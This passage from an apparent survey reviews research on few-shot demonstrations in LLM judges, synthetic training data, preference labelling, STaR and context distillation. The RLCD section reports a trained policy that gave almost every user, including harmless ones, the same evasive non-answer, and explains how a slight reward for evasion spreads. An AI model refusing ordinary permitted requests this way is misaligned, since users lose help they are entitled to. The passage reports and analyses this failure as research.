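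These experiments used base models to classify single texts. They do not show whether the same effects appear in a judge that compares two responses, but recency bias could explain why GPT-3.5 began to favour the second answer. Zheng and colleagues list their demonstrations as "A is better, B is better, and tie". If the prompt used that order, the "B" verdict came after the "A" verdict. They did not test other orders, so this explanation is a guess. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) lists the influence of examples in the prompt as a known bias of judges and calls it context bias.

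### Remedies for biased labels

Zhao and colleagues correct the model's output with a method called contextual calibration:

1. Keep the demonstrations but replace the real input with one that has no content, such as "N/A".
2. Record the probability p₀(y) that the model gives each label y. An unbiased model would give every label the same probability.
3. For each real input, divide the label's probability p(y) by p₀(y) and choose the label with the highest result.

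In the paper's example, the model gave "positive" a probability of 61.8% for the input "N/A". Suppose it then gives a real review 60% for "positive" and 40% for "negative". Calibration divides each probability by the one for "N/A", which gives 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05, so the label becomes "negative". This in effect raises the threshold for "positive" from 50% to 61.8%. Calibration improved average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

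Calibration corrects a constant bias towards one label, but the order of the demonstrations can also change how well the model distinguishes between inputs. Lu and colleagues found that accuracy still varied widely between orders after calibration. *Fairness-guided Few-shot Prompting for Large Language Models* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports the same for the first LLaMA models. Calibration also requires the probabilities, which a judge that returns only text does not provide.

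Ma and colleagues use the empty input to choose the demonstrations instead. They score a prompt by the entropy of the model's answer,

−Σ p₀(y) log p₀(y),

which is highest when all labels are equally likely. With eight candidate demonstrations there are 109,600 possible selections and orders, too many to test. Their search therefore starts with an empty prompt and repeatedly adds, at the front, whichever demonstration raises the score most, until none raises it. This takes at most 36 checks. Prompts with higher scores tended to be more accurate, but the score alone cannot guarantee accuracy. A model that gave every label the same probability for every input would get the highest possible score and be useless.

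A simpler precaution is to balance the labels in the demonstrations, as Zheng and colleagues did with one example of each verdict. This removes majority-label bias but not recency bias. It may also misrepresent the task, since a prompt in which a third of the verdicts are ties suggests that ties are common.

When a judge compares two responses, averaging its log odds over both orders corrects a bias towards the label "B" that comes from the demonstrations, as well as the judge's original position bias. This works because the second response is always labelled "B". Suppose the evidence for a response contributes s to its log odds, and the demonstrations add c to the log odds of whichever response is labelled "B". The judge's log odds for that response are s − c when it comes first and s + c when it comes second, and the average is s.

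The way the developer combines the two results can also change the label. If a judge gives a response a probability of 0.8 in one order and 0.4 in the other, Lee and colleagues' averaging produces a weak preference of 0.6, whereas Zheng and colleagues' rule produces a tie. Averaging keeps more information if the probabilities are meaningful. Neither method removes a bias towards "tie", because swapping the responses does not change that label. A judge that scores one response at a time has no order to swap, and demonstrations might pull its scores towards the ones they show.

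Rotating the demonstrations addresses bias from their order. With three demonstrations, three rotations put each one last exactly once. A developer can vary the rotation from item to item, which turns a systematic bias into random noise, or average the results of all three rotations for every item. If a call with demonstrations costs four times as much as a zero-shot call, averaging three rotations in both response orders costs 24 times as much as a single zero-shot call, while zero-shot judging in both orders costs twice as much as that single call.

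Repeated sampling is a poor substitute for these corrections, because every sample shares the prompt's bias. For PaLM 2, averaging over 16 samples of reasoning lowered agreement with human labels on summaries from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how random the sampling was. Lee and colleagues suspect that the added randomness made the reasoning worse.

### Judges from 2025 and 2026

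Soumik (2026) reports in *Judging the Judges* (a different paper from the one by Shi and colleagues) that position bias is now negligible. Five judges, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared pairs of identical responses. The shares of verdicts for the first and second responses differed by at most 0.04.

The test behind this result is too easy to show whether judges have improved since 2023. Zheng and colleagues found that their judges always declared a tie when the two answers were identical but often contradicted themselves when the answers were only similar. A fair comparison would need similar but distinct answers. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports that even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet remain highly susceptible to several kinds of bias.

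Soumik found a much larger bias towards formatting. When two responses had the same content, four of the five judges strongly preferred the one with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of verdicts for the formatted response was 76 percentage points higher than its share for the plain one. In a check of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version only 57% of the time on average. Swapping the order of the responses cannot correct this bias, because a judge that always prefers Markdown picks the same response in either order.

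Changes to the prompt could still improve agreement with humans. Soumik combined swapping with a scoring rubric and step-by-step reasoning. On 400 MT-Bench comparisons, this raised agreement by 11.5 points to 69.5% for Claude Sonnet 4, and by 7.5 points to 71.0% for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were smaller and could be due to chance. None of the nine methods in the study used demonstrations, so the results don't show how demonstrations would compare.

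*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) tested four open models as judges, which scored texts in 27 languages from 1 to 5 under nine kinds of prompt. One kind added examples of high-quality and low-quality responses. Most of the texts were human-written reference answers, so changes in the scores came from the judge and the prompt rather than from differences in model output.

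The choice of prompt alone explained 1.2% of the variation in scores, and the choice of judge explained 8.7%. The interaction between the two explained another 5.6%, so the same prompt often affected different judges differently. For example, when the prompt had no demonstrations or other additions, Gemma 3 gave reference answers an average score of only 2.29, far below the other judges. With every other kind of prompt, including the one with demonstrations, its scores fell within the others' range. Demonstrations and the other additions all seem to have corrected the problem with this judge.

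Mehrabi and colleagues also compared the scores from seven of the prompts with human scores on three datasets. Giving the judge a role, such as expert evaluator, produced the highest average correlation, 0.483, which was higher than demonstrations produced. Among all nine prompts, asking for step-by-step reasoning gave the steadiest scores across languages, but it did not consistently give the highest agreement with humans.

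Two other studies from 2026, which did not vary demonstrations, also find that stable labels can be wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small judge models scored 300 responses three times each. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of responses, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. Their correlations with the average human score were 0.275 and 0.340. The human raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another, so disagreement among people cannot explain the judges' low correlations. LLaMA-3-8B's scores were also 23 points too high on average, on a 100-point scale. All the responses came from a very weak model, though, so the judges might do better on more typical responses.

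*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that model judges agreed with themselves on 86% of repeated trials but with one another on only 76%. Rerunning a single judge therefore underestimates how much the labels depend on the choice of model.

*Order Matters* (2025) compares the effect of reordering demonstrations with the effect of choosing different ones. Like Lu and colleagues four years earlier, it finds that the order has a significant effect and that a universally good order is hard to identify.

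Consistency and human agreement can therefore also diverge in judges newer than those of 2023. There is less evidence on whether demonstrations still make judges more consistent, because none of these newer studies repeats Zheng and colleagues' test, which presented similar answers in both orders, with and without demonstrations. The judges they name date from 2024 and 2025, so a developer using a stronger model from late 2026 would have to run that test on it and check its labels against a sample of human labels.

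## Training experiments with generated questions and answers

Two studies of text classification used GPT-3.5 Turbo to generate training data with and without demonstrations, then trained student models on that data and tested them on real data. In both, a plain zero-shot prompt usually produced poor training data. The second study also tried a zero-shot prompt with varied topics, which often worked at least as well as demonstrations.

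### Demonstrations against a plain request

*Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2023) covered ten tasks, from sorting news by topic to detecting humour. Li, Zhu and colleagues gave the teacher a role, such as film critic, and asked it for texts with a given label until they had 3,000 per label. For the few-shot datasets, each call also included a few real texts with their labels, drawn at random from a pool of 10% of the original training set.

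The students were classifiers built on RoBERTa and on BERT, a similar model from 2018. The researchers ran every experiment three times and averaged the scores. The table gives the BERT student's scores on six of the tasks, measured in macro-F1, which gives rare labels the same weight as common ones.

| Task | Generated, no demonstrations | Generated, with demonstrations | The demonstration pool itself | Real data |
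|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 89.3 | 91.5 | 93.1 | 95.3 |
| Film reviews | 81.2 | 81.1 | 77.4 | 87.6 |
| Irony in tweets | 63.4 | 81.5 | 67.3 | 72.2 |
| Sarcastic headlines | 51.1 | 63.6 | 76.1 | 89.9 |
| Financial news | 48.2 | 70.6 | 72.5 | 83.2 |
| Humour | 56.0 | 86.9 | 94.8 | 97.0 |

Across all ten tasks, demonstrations raised the average score by about 10 points with either student model. Nearly all of the gain came from tasks that crowd workers had ranked as subjective. With BERT, the gain averaged under 2 points on the four most objective tasks and nearly 17 on the other six.

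This fits the distinction between recognising a task and learning one. GPT-3.5 had already learned what a sports report looks like. But the sarcasm dataset consists of headlines from The Onion, a satirical newspaper, and from HuffPost, so "sarcastic" in effect means "written like The Onion". A few real headlines convey this much better than the word "sarcastic".

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the prompts differed in more than the demonstrations. The zero-shot prompt regularly included a request for something more diverse, while the few-shot prompt included an instruction to the teacher not to just reword the examples. Second, the few-shot condition used real data that the zero-shot condition lacked. A developer who has real data could train on it directly, and with BERT this worked better than training on the few-shot data on seven of the ten tasks. Training on both beat training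 on the real data alone on five tasks and made little difference on the rest.

### Topic lists against demonstrations

Li, Bonatti and colleagues (2024), in *Data Generation Using Large Language Models for Text Classification*, compared five prompts on six tasks: film reviews, emotions in tweets, news topics, ratings in Amazon reviews, whether one sentence follows from another, and BoolQ's yes-or-no questions about a passage. One prompt was zero-shot. Another was zero-shot but named a topic drawn at random from 500 that GPT-4 had written. The other three contained one, three and five demonstrations, respectively, from a pool of 100 real examples. Each prompt produced 1,000 items per task for training the student, RoBERTa.

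When students trained on generated data alone, the topic prompt and the one-demonstration prompt were the two best on every task except Amazon reviews. The topic prompt was the best or close to the best on BoolQ, news topics, sentence pairs and emotions. The plain zero-shot prompt gave the worst results on four of the six tasks. After the researchers added the 100 real examples to each training set, the topic prompt did best on BoolQ, emotions and sentence pairs, while prompts with several demonstrations did best on film reviews and news topics.

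Plain zero-shot data was also the least diverse, and topic data usually the most. A plain request for an angry tweet is the same in every call, so only random sampling varies the output, and an instruction-tuned model tends to produce the same few ideas. A topic list changes the request each time. Freshly drawn demonstrations also change it, which may explain part of the 10-point gain in the earlier study. Li, Zhu and colleagues found that their few-shot data was generally more diverse than their zero-shot data, though less diverse than real data. Their film-review prompt already named a genre from a list, and with BERT this was the only task on which demonstrations didn't help. Demonstrations may therefore help less when the prompt already varies, but the evidence is weak because they also added little on spam detection, where the prompt had no such list.

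BoolQ was an exception, because plain zero-shot data initially did best. The teacher received the required answer, true or false, before it wrote the question, and its wording often gave the answer away. For example, it wrote "Did the Mars Exploration Rover mission only involve one rover?" for the answer "false". A student can learn to associate "only" or "not" with "false" without reading the passage. The researchers therefore had the teacher reword each question as a search query without seeing the answer.

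| Prompt | Questions with giveaway words | F1, original questions | F1, reworded questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain zero-shot | 11 | 0.71 | not tested |
| Zero-shot with topics | 230 | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| One demonstration | 131 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Three demonstrations | 90 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Five demonstrations | 57 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

The paper attributes the giveaway words to the prompts with demonstrations, but its counts are highest for the topic prompt, which had no demonstrations, and fall as the number of demonstrations grows. After rewording, the topic data gave an F1 of 0.77, the same as 1,000 real items. Rewording did not help the datasets made with three or five demonstrations, so they must have had some other fault. The table gives one score per prompt without a range, so small differences may be due to chance.

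Writing a text to fit a label seems to be easier for a model than labelling a text. GPT-3.5 scored 0.30 when Li, Bonatti and colleagues asked it to classify the emotions in tweets. Student models trained on tweets it had written scored 0.40 on average across the five prompts, and 0.57 with the 100 real examples added. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so all these gains may differ in size with current teachers.

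### Base and instruction-tuned teachers

A base model only continues text, so after a request for a maths problem it may write a second request or advice for teachers. Demonstrations in the prompt make a new problem the most plausible continuation.

The prompt in *BARE* (Zhu, Asawa and colleagues, 2025) contains a short description of the task, followed by three complete problems separated by lines that read EXAMPLE START and EXAMPLE END. It finishes with another EXAMPLE START, so the model's most likely continuation is a fourth problem in the same layout. A program can then use the end marker to cut off whatever follows. The researchers say that this step needs demonstrations only to ensure the format.

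BARE (Base-Refine) combines two teachers. A base model writes each item, and an instruction-tuned model then corrects errors and ambiguities without changing the theme. Every teacher that wrote new items had the same three demonstrations in its prompt, so the study can compare the teachers but not measure what the demonstrations contributed.

In the maths experiment, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-70B each wrote 1,000 word problems with solutions. The student was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and the test was a sample of 500 GSM8K problems. Lower average similarity means more diversity.

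| Training data | Average similarity | Student's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 21.8% |
| Instruction-tuned teacher | 0.421 | 17.8% |
| Base teacher | 0.313 | 22.4% |
| Instruction-tuned, refined by the same model | 0.422 | 25.4% |
| Base, refined by the instruction-tuned model | 0.305 | 29.8% |
| Instruction-tuned, refined by GPT-4o | 0.421 | 30.8% |
| Base, refined by GPT-4o | 0.302 | 35.8% |

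Training on the base teacher's unrefined problems left the student's score about the same, and training on the instruction-tuned teacher's problems seems to have lowered it. But another table in the same paper gives 22.4% for the instruction-tuned teacher's problems, which would make the two teachers' results equal.

The refined datasets are better evidence that diversity helped. Starting from the base model's problems raised the score by 4.4 points with one refiner and 5.0 points with the other. With 500 test problems, each score has a margin of error of about 4 points, so neither difference is conclusive alone, but both are in the same direction. Using GPT-4o instead of Llama as the refiner gave a slightly larger gain of 5.4 to 6.0 points, so correcting the items mattered at least as much as varying them.

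The base teacher was also more diverse on two other tasks. When the teachers wrote 500 messages for internet newsgroups and chose the group themselves, the base model covered 19 of the 20 groups and the instruction-tuned model 14, even though the base model used a lower sampling temperature, which normally makes outputs less varied. *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (El-Hajjami and Salinesi, 2025) cites an explanation by Zhang and colleagues (2025) that people who rate responses prefer familiar text, so training on their ratings pushes a model towards a few typical outputs even where many would be appropriate. Researchers call this narrowing mode collapse.

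### How copying narrows a dataset

On one task, the base teacher produced less diverse questions than the instruction-tuned teacher, with an average similarity of about 0.47 compared with 0.39. The task was to write coding questions in the style of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, that ask what a described program should output for a given input. Zhu, Asawa and colleagues inspected the outputs and found that the base model was repeating phrases from the demonstrations.

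Copying also made the data look better on their measure of quality. They showed GPT-4o one generated item among three real ones, asked it to pick the worst, and counted how often it failed to pick the generated one. GPT-4o failed 57% of the time on coding questions from the 70B base teacher and 49% of the time on those from the 70B instruction-tuned teacher. The copied phrases looked real because they came from real questions, so filtering only for realism would keep them.

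Average pairwise similarity for n items is

(2 / (n(n − 1))) · Σ sᵢⱼ,

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity of items i and j and the sum runs over every pair once. Four coding questions make six pairs. Suppose that every pair starts at 0.3, and that two questions rise to 0.8 if both contain the same phrase from a demonstration.

| Questions with the copied phrase | Pairs at 0.8 | Pairs at 0.3 | Average similarity |
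|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 6 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.80 |

In a large dataset, the first copies change the average much less. If a share c of the items contain the phrase, only about c² of the pairs consist of two items that contain it. If 200 of 1,000 questions contain the phrase, about 4% of the pairs rise to 0.8, and the average goes from 0.30 to 0.32. A developer could easily overlook this, even though one question in five repeats the same words. A near-duplicate filter like the one in Self-Instruct would also pass most of these questions, because they share only the phrase.

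Two datasets can also have the same average similarity but very different contents. In one set of four questions, every pair has a similarity of 0.4. In another, the questions form two pairs of exact duplicates, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0.1 between questions from different pairs. The average is again (2 × 1 + 4 × 0.1) / 6 = 0.4, but the second set contains only two different questions.

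Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets*, propose a score that tells these sets apart. For each item i, it computes

exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ),

which is close to 1 if the item resembles only itself and close to ½ if it has one duplicate. The score is the sum over all items, and τ sets how sharply it separates similar items. With τ = 0.1, the first set scores 3.97 and the second 2.00, roughly the number of different questions in each.

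They also sort the older measures into three families. Some count repeated word sequences, which catches copied phrases but, like Self-Instruct's filter, misses paraphrases. Others compare embeddings, which capture meaning and some aspects of style. The rest compare the data with a reference collection, which someone has to assemble. Any measure should cover only the parts of an item that need to vary. In a sentiment dataset, for example, it should cover the reviews but not the labels, which can only be "positive" or "negative".

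### Remedies for narrow datasets

Zhu, Asawa and colleagues tested several ways to get more varied output from an instruction-tuned teacher. They used GPT-4o because Llama models often strayed from the task when given the more complicated prompts. The table gives average similarity for two tasks, with the base model for comparison.

| Teacher and prompt | Emails | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, same three demonstrations | 0.574 | 0.427 |
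| GPT-4o, fresh demonstrations for each call | 0.511 | 0.463 |
| GPT-4o, a different persona for each call | 0.580 | 0.308 |
| GPT-4o, several items per call | 0.363 | 0.347 |
| Llama-3.1-70B base, same three demonstrations | 0.350 | 0.313 |

Changing the demonstrations between prompts should stop any one phrase from spreading through the whole dataset. It made the emails more diverse but the maths problems less diverse, and the researchers do not explain why. The three fixed maths problems may have been unusual enough to make GPT-4o depart from its usual word problems. One involves iron nickels worth $3 each and another a hot-dog-eating record. Problems drawn at random from GSM8K may more often have resembled what the model would write anyway.

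Fresh demonstrations also require a supply of real examples. Lee and colleagues' tree method avoids this by using generated items as the next demonstrations, but errors and quirks can then pass from one item to the next.

Of the GPT-4o prompts, those with personas produced the most varied maths problems, but the researchers attribute this more to incidental details than to the mathematical content. For example, a problem about a sailor's ropes and one about a baker's loaves can require the same calculation. Their embeddings differ, but a student learning arithmetic may gain little from the second problem.

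Asking for several items in one call helped on both tasks. The model can see what it has already written and avoid repeating it, whereas separate calls have no knowledge of one another. El-Hajjami and Salinesi tested the effect on students. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, wrote software requirements for four classification tasks, either one or 20 per call, with 500 per label. They then trained BERT on each dataset five times. Asking for 20 at once lowered average similarity by 22–28% and raised F1 on every task:

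| Task | One per call | 20 per call |
|---|---|---|
| Security or not | 0.325 | 0.763 |
| Quality requirement or not | 0.430 | 0.590 |
| Functional or not | 0.365 | 0.425 |
| Type of defect | 0.414 | 0.526 |

The smallest gain, on functional requirements, is uncertain because scores for the 20-per-call data had a standard deviation of 0.10 across runs. Batches also cut the number of calls, but the teacher had to return each batch as one JSON list, so a single formatting error could lose all 20 items. A demonstration of a correct list, or constrained decoding, would reduce that risk.

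Topic lists need no real examples and worked well in the classification study. Li, Bonatti and colleagues stress that the topics should suit the source. They had GPT-4 list subjects of Twitter posts for the emotion task and Amazon's product categories for the reviews. A general list of topics might have produced varied texts unlike those on either site.

Refinement by a second model improves items but does not make them more diverse. In BARE, average similarity stayed almost the same after refinement, whether it had been low or high. On the coding task it was 0.477 before and 0.481 after, so the refiner evidently did not remove the repetition. Refinement can also make the data worse for training. On PubMedQA, a set of medical questions, student models trained on the 70B base model's unrefined data scored 73%, while those trained on data refined by GPT-4o scored 63%. The test had only 100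 questions, so part of the drop may be due to chance.

A developer can also use several teachers. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) had language models answer the questions in an existing dataset. Either one model answered all the questions, or four models from different developers each answered a share. The students were two Llama 3.1 models. To measure how far training had narrowed a student's answers, Schaffelder and Gatt computed the perplexity of those answers under the student model as it was before this training. A text has low perplexity when the model can predict it well.

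The 8B student's answers had an average perplexity of 1.30 before training. This fell to 1.26 after training on answers from one model but rose to 1.38 after training on answers from four. Training on human answers raised it to 2.68, so using four models instead of one made up only a small part of the difference between one model's answers and human answers. Higher perplexity alone could have meant that the answers had become erratic, but students trained on the four-model data also predicted human-written text better than those trained on one model's answers.

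### How much diversity matters to the student

To link diversity to student performance, researchers have to vary a dataset's diversity while keeping its size and source fixed. In *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026) did this by having GPT-4.1 rewrite GSM8K problems. The narrowest of their seven datasets consisted of about 1,000 versions of each of seven problems. For the broadest, GPT-4.1 took 10% of GSM8K's training problems and rewrote each one nine times. Every prompt contained the same three demonstrations of rewriting and an instruction to use creative names and contexts. GPT-5.2 wrote the solutions, and the students were copies of the base model Llama-3.2-1B.

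The researchers separate two ways in which a generated dataset can differ from a reference dataset:

fidelity = exp(−N/κ)

diversity = exp(−(W − N)/κ).

N is the average distance from a generated item to the nearest reference item. W is the average distance between generated items and the reference items they are matched to, when the matching must use every reference item equally. κ is the average distance between two random reference items.

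For example, suppose the reference contains four kinds of problem in equal numbers, with distance 0 within a kind and 1 between kinds. Two random items differ in kind three times in four, so κ = 0.75. If the teacher writes only one kind, each item has a match at distance 0, so N = 0 and fidelity is 1. But three quarters of the items must be matched to another kind, so W = 0.75 and diversity is exp(−1) = 0.37. If the teacher writes two kinds in equal numbers, W falls to 0.5 and diversity rises to 0.51.

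Across the seven datasets, diversity had a correlation of 0.973 with the students' accuracy on GSM8K, while fidelity had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy. This is strong evidence that a few variations on each of many problems are more useful for training than a thousand variations on a few problems, even when the names and settings differ. It is weaker evidence for this measure of diversity, because with only seven datasets, almost any quantity that rises with the number of source problems would correlate closely with accuracy.

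The broader datasets also contained more of the original GSM8K problems, which could have helped the students. But a student trained on one rewrite of each problem in GSM8K's training set, and none of the originals, did better than one trained on the originals. The variety of the problems therefore seems to have mattered more than including human-written ones.

In *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained student models with 124 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on generated data of varying diversity. For questions about long documents, they varied diversity by replacing some questions with paraphrases of others, and for short stories, by changing the number of topics. They measured diversity as the share of five-word sequences in the data that were unique. In the main experiment, more diverse data generally gave a lower error on real test data,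 but generated data never did as well as the same amount of real data.

This was true even of stories that were more diverse than the real ones. Many of the generated stories were unlike anything in the real collection, so they did not vary in the ways that the test requires. The mismatch with the real stories tended to grow as the researchers added topics. The teacher also had to write exactly five sentences of at most 15 words each, and its stories differed noticeably in length from the real ones.

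The effect of diversity also depended on the student's size. In a follow-up on the document questions with different amounts of data, the smallest student did worse as diversity rose, while the 1-billion-parameter student improved at first and then declined. The researchers suggest that small models struggle with long documents and that varied questions make the data even harder to fit. When they added generated items to about 2,000 real ones, the less diverse question sets helped most. Adding generated stories gradually made the students worse.

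Optimising a prompt only for diversity can lower F1. El-Hajjami and Salinesi had GPT-4.1 nano revise its own prompt repeatedly, scoring each version by how dissimilar its outputs were. F1 was 32.5 points higher than with the ordinary prompt, which generated 20 texts per call, on functional requirements and 1.9 higher on quality, but 4.5 lower on security and 7.8 lower on defects. Average similarity in the final datasets hardly changed on security, functional requirements or defects, so it cannot explain effects this large. The revised prompts may have changed what the model wrote about, or how well the texts fitted their labels.

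In BARE's coding experiments, too, more varied questions did not consistently produce better students. With the 8B teachers, the student trained on the base model's repetitive questions scored 24.9%, while the one trained on the instruction-tuned model's more varied questions scored 20.6%. Raising the instruction-tuned teacher's temperature from 0.5 to 1.0 lowered the average similarity between questions from 0.450 to 0.365, but the student's score also fell, from 22.9% to 20.1%. That drop is small enough to be chance. But GPT-4o also mistook the generated questions for real ones less often at the higher temperature, 33% of the time instead of 53%, so some of the added variety probably came from worse questions.

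## Training experiments with preference labels and generated reasoning

A demonstration in a labelling prompt influences the final model only through the preference labels. The labels train a reward model, also called a preference model. Its scores then guide reinforcement learning of the policy, the model that answers users. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) followed one set of demonstrations through all these steps.

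### Constitutional AI's demonstrations in a second pipeline

Yang and colleagues rebuilt Constitutional AI's labelling procedure to compare it with their own method. A base LLaMA model with 7 or 30 billion parameters wrote two responses to each of about 40,000 conversations, many of them offensive, and then judged which response was less harmful. It did this both without demonstrations and with those that Bai and colleagues had published. The policy started from LLaMA-7B in every run, so the sizes in the table refer only to the model that wrote and labelled the responses. The table shows how often the resulting preference models agreed with people about harmlessness.

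| Labelling model | Without demonstrations | With demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 35.6% | 40.6% |
| LLaMA-30B | 45.7% | 57.0% |

Only the larger model with demonstrations scored above the 50% expected from guessing, and not by much. The gains of 5.0 and 11.3 points are larger than the 2.7 points that Lee and colleagues found for harmlessness with PaLM 2. Yang and colleagues suggest that a small model asked which response is "less harmful" may pick the worse one because the question contains the word "harmful". If so, demonstrations with correct verdicts would help by clarifying the question. They also note that some of the written principles require helpfulness too, which can conflict with harmlessness.

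The policy trained on the best of these labels gave almost everyone the same reply. When a user mentioned they had just flown from Los Angeles to Atlanta, it answered, "I'm sorry, I'm not sure how I can help with that," and offered to ask some questions. It said nearly the same thing to a user who wanted insults and to one who wanted to break into a storage shed. The policy trained on LLaMA-30B's zero-shot labels did not collapse this way. However, Yang and colleagues show only five replies from the collapsed policy and do not count how often it gave the generic one.

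The automatic evaluation did not detect that the policy gave the same evasive reply in every conversation. GPT-4 compared each policy's replies with those of a policy trained by the researchers' own method. With demonstrations in the labelling prompt, the LLaMA-30B version won 57.9% of comparisons on harmlessness, up from 39.7% without them. On helpfulness it won 43.1%, down from 44.7%, a difference small enough to be chance. GPT-4 saw only one conversation at a time, so it could not detect the repetition, and an evasive reply is only a small disadvantage when many of the requests are offensive.

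### How more accurate labels can lead to a worse policy

Reinforcement learning of this kind raises the policy's average reward and subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model. If r is the reward, β the strength of the penalty and π₀ the original model, the best possible policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

Suppose the original model gives an evasive reply once in a thousand times, and this reply earns a reward one point higher than any other. The best policy then gives the evasive reply 13% of the time with β = 0.2 and 96% of the time with β = 0.1. A slight but consistent preference for evasion can therefore make most replies evasive, even if the labels agree with people more often than before.

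Yang and colleagues suspect that the demonstrations caused this preference because they dealt only with harmlessness and so weakened the written principles' emphasis on helpfulness. Another experiment in the paper gives this idea some support. When the researchers removed helpfulness from the prompts and used no demonstrations, the policy trained by their own method often gave replies unrelated to the conversation, so a signal about harmlessness alone was apparently enough to cause the problem. But the demonstrations may also have made the labels more decisive, in which case the same amount of training would have moved the policy further toward the kind of reply labelled as better.

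Researchers could separate these explanations by labeling the same pairs of responses with four prompts and training a policy on each set of labels, using the same settings and several random seeds.

| Demonstrations in the labelling prompt | If the authors are right |
|---|---|
| None | No collapse |
| Harmlessness only | Collapse |
| Half harmlessness, half helpfulness | No collapse |
| Same layout, but about grammar | No collapse |

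The helpfulness demonstrations should include harmless requests in which the evasive reply is labelled as worse. Collapse of the policy would be measured by the share of harmless requests that receive nearly identical replies. If the policy collapsed with all three sets of demonstrations, the subject of the demonstrations would not be the cause. Without any training, the labelling model could also compare an evasive reply with a useful one for a few hundred harmless requests under each prompt.

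### STaR's loop

With generated reasoning, the student trains directly on text that the demonstrations helped to produce. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, started with the base model GPT-J and a set of problems with known answers but no reasoning. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Put a few worked problems with reasoning in the prompt, and have the model write reasoning and an answer for every problem in the training set.
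2. Keep the reasoning that ends in the right answer.
3. For each failed problem, mark the right answer in the prompt and ask again. If the new reasoning reaches that answer, keep it and delete the hint, as if the model had solved the problem alone.
4. Train a fresh copy of the original model on everything kept.
5. Repeat the process with the trained model until accuracy stops rising.

On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, GPT-J scored 36.6% when prompted with ten demonstrations and 60.0% when trained on answers without reasoning. STaR reached 68.8% without the hints and 72.5% with them. On the GSM8K word problems, STaR reached only 10.7%, compared with 3.1% for prompting and 5.8% for training on answers without reasoning. GPT-J is very weak compared with current models, so the algorithm is of more lasting interest than the scores.

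A filter that keeps only right answers can still let through wrong reasoning. Suppose that GPT-J works out some of the five-option CommonsenseQA problems and guesses at random on the rest. An accuracy of 36.6% would then mean that it works out 20.8% of the problems and guesses another 15.8% correctly, so 43% of the reasoning that passes the filter in the first round would accompany a lucky guess. If the problems had two options and the model worked out the same share of them, the figure would be 66%. Zelikman and colleagues did find poor reasoning alongside right answers. In one common type, the model asserted that the answer had the property the question asked about but never explained why. When they sampled more randomly instead of giving hints, the model reached more right answers through wrong reasoning, and training on these made the models worse.

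### Keeping or dropping the demonstrations in later rounds

After the first round, the trained model no longer needs demonstrations to write reasoning before its answer. Zelikman and colleagues report that keeping the demonstrations in later rounds made no substantial difference to final performance when they used hints. They also report that including demonstrations during training raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 60.9% to 68.8% without hints and from 69.9% to 72.5% with hints. With 1,221 test questions, the 2.6-point gain may be chance, which would reconcile the two statements, but the 7.9-point gain is too large to be chance.

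The demonstrations had a clearer effect on style. When Zelikman and colleagues left them out of later rounds, the reasoning drifted increasingly far from the original examples. Keeping them greatly reduced this drift, though the paper doesn't measure it. Drift can be useful because the model is no longer limited by the quality and difficulty of ten handwritten examples. Leaving out the demonstrations also shortens the prompts, which makes each round faster, but the model gradually became worse at using the hints. The researchers recommend keeping the demonstrations when a consistent style matters and dropping them when speed matters.

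### Context distillation

STaR's hints are a form of context distillation, in which a student learns to behave without some part of the prompt as the teacher behaved with it. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) credits the idea to Askell and colleagues (2021) and Snell and colleagues (2022). According to *Training Plug-n-Play Knowledge Modules with Deep Context Distillation* (2025), its original purpose was to build task instructions or reasoning steps into a model. The teacher and student are often the same model. Training reduces the difference between their predictions at each token,

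Σₜ D( P_teacher(· | c, x, y₍<ₜ₎), P_student(· | x, y₍<ₜ₎) ),

where x is the request, c the extra context, y₍<ₜ₎ the response so far, and D a measure of the distance between two probability distributions. In off-policy distillation the teacher writes the response y. In on-policy distillation the student writes it, and the teacher, which can see the context, supplies its own probabilities for each token.

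A developer who generates data with a few-shot prompt and then trains a student without the demonstrations is doing off-policy context distillation, whether or not the developer calls it that. The average loss over the teacher's outputs splits into two parts:

E[−log P_student(a | q\*)] = H(P_teacher) + KL(P_teacher ‖ P_student).

The entropy H does not depend on the student, so training can reduce only the second part. That part reaches zero when the student gives every output the same probability that the teacher gave it with the demonstrations in its prompt. For example, if the demonstrations raised the teacher's share of one-step arithmetic problems from a third to 80%, a perfectly trained student would also write 80% one-step problems, but without demonstrations in its prompt.

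If the developer draws a new set of demonstrations for each call, the student learns the teacher's average behaviour across all the sets. It fully picks up a layout that every set shares, but a phrase from a single set has only a weak effect on it.

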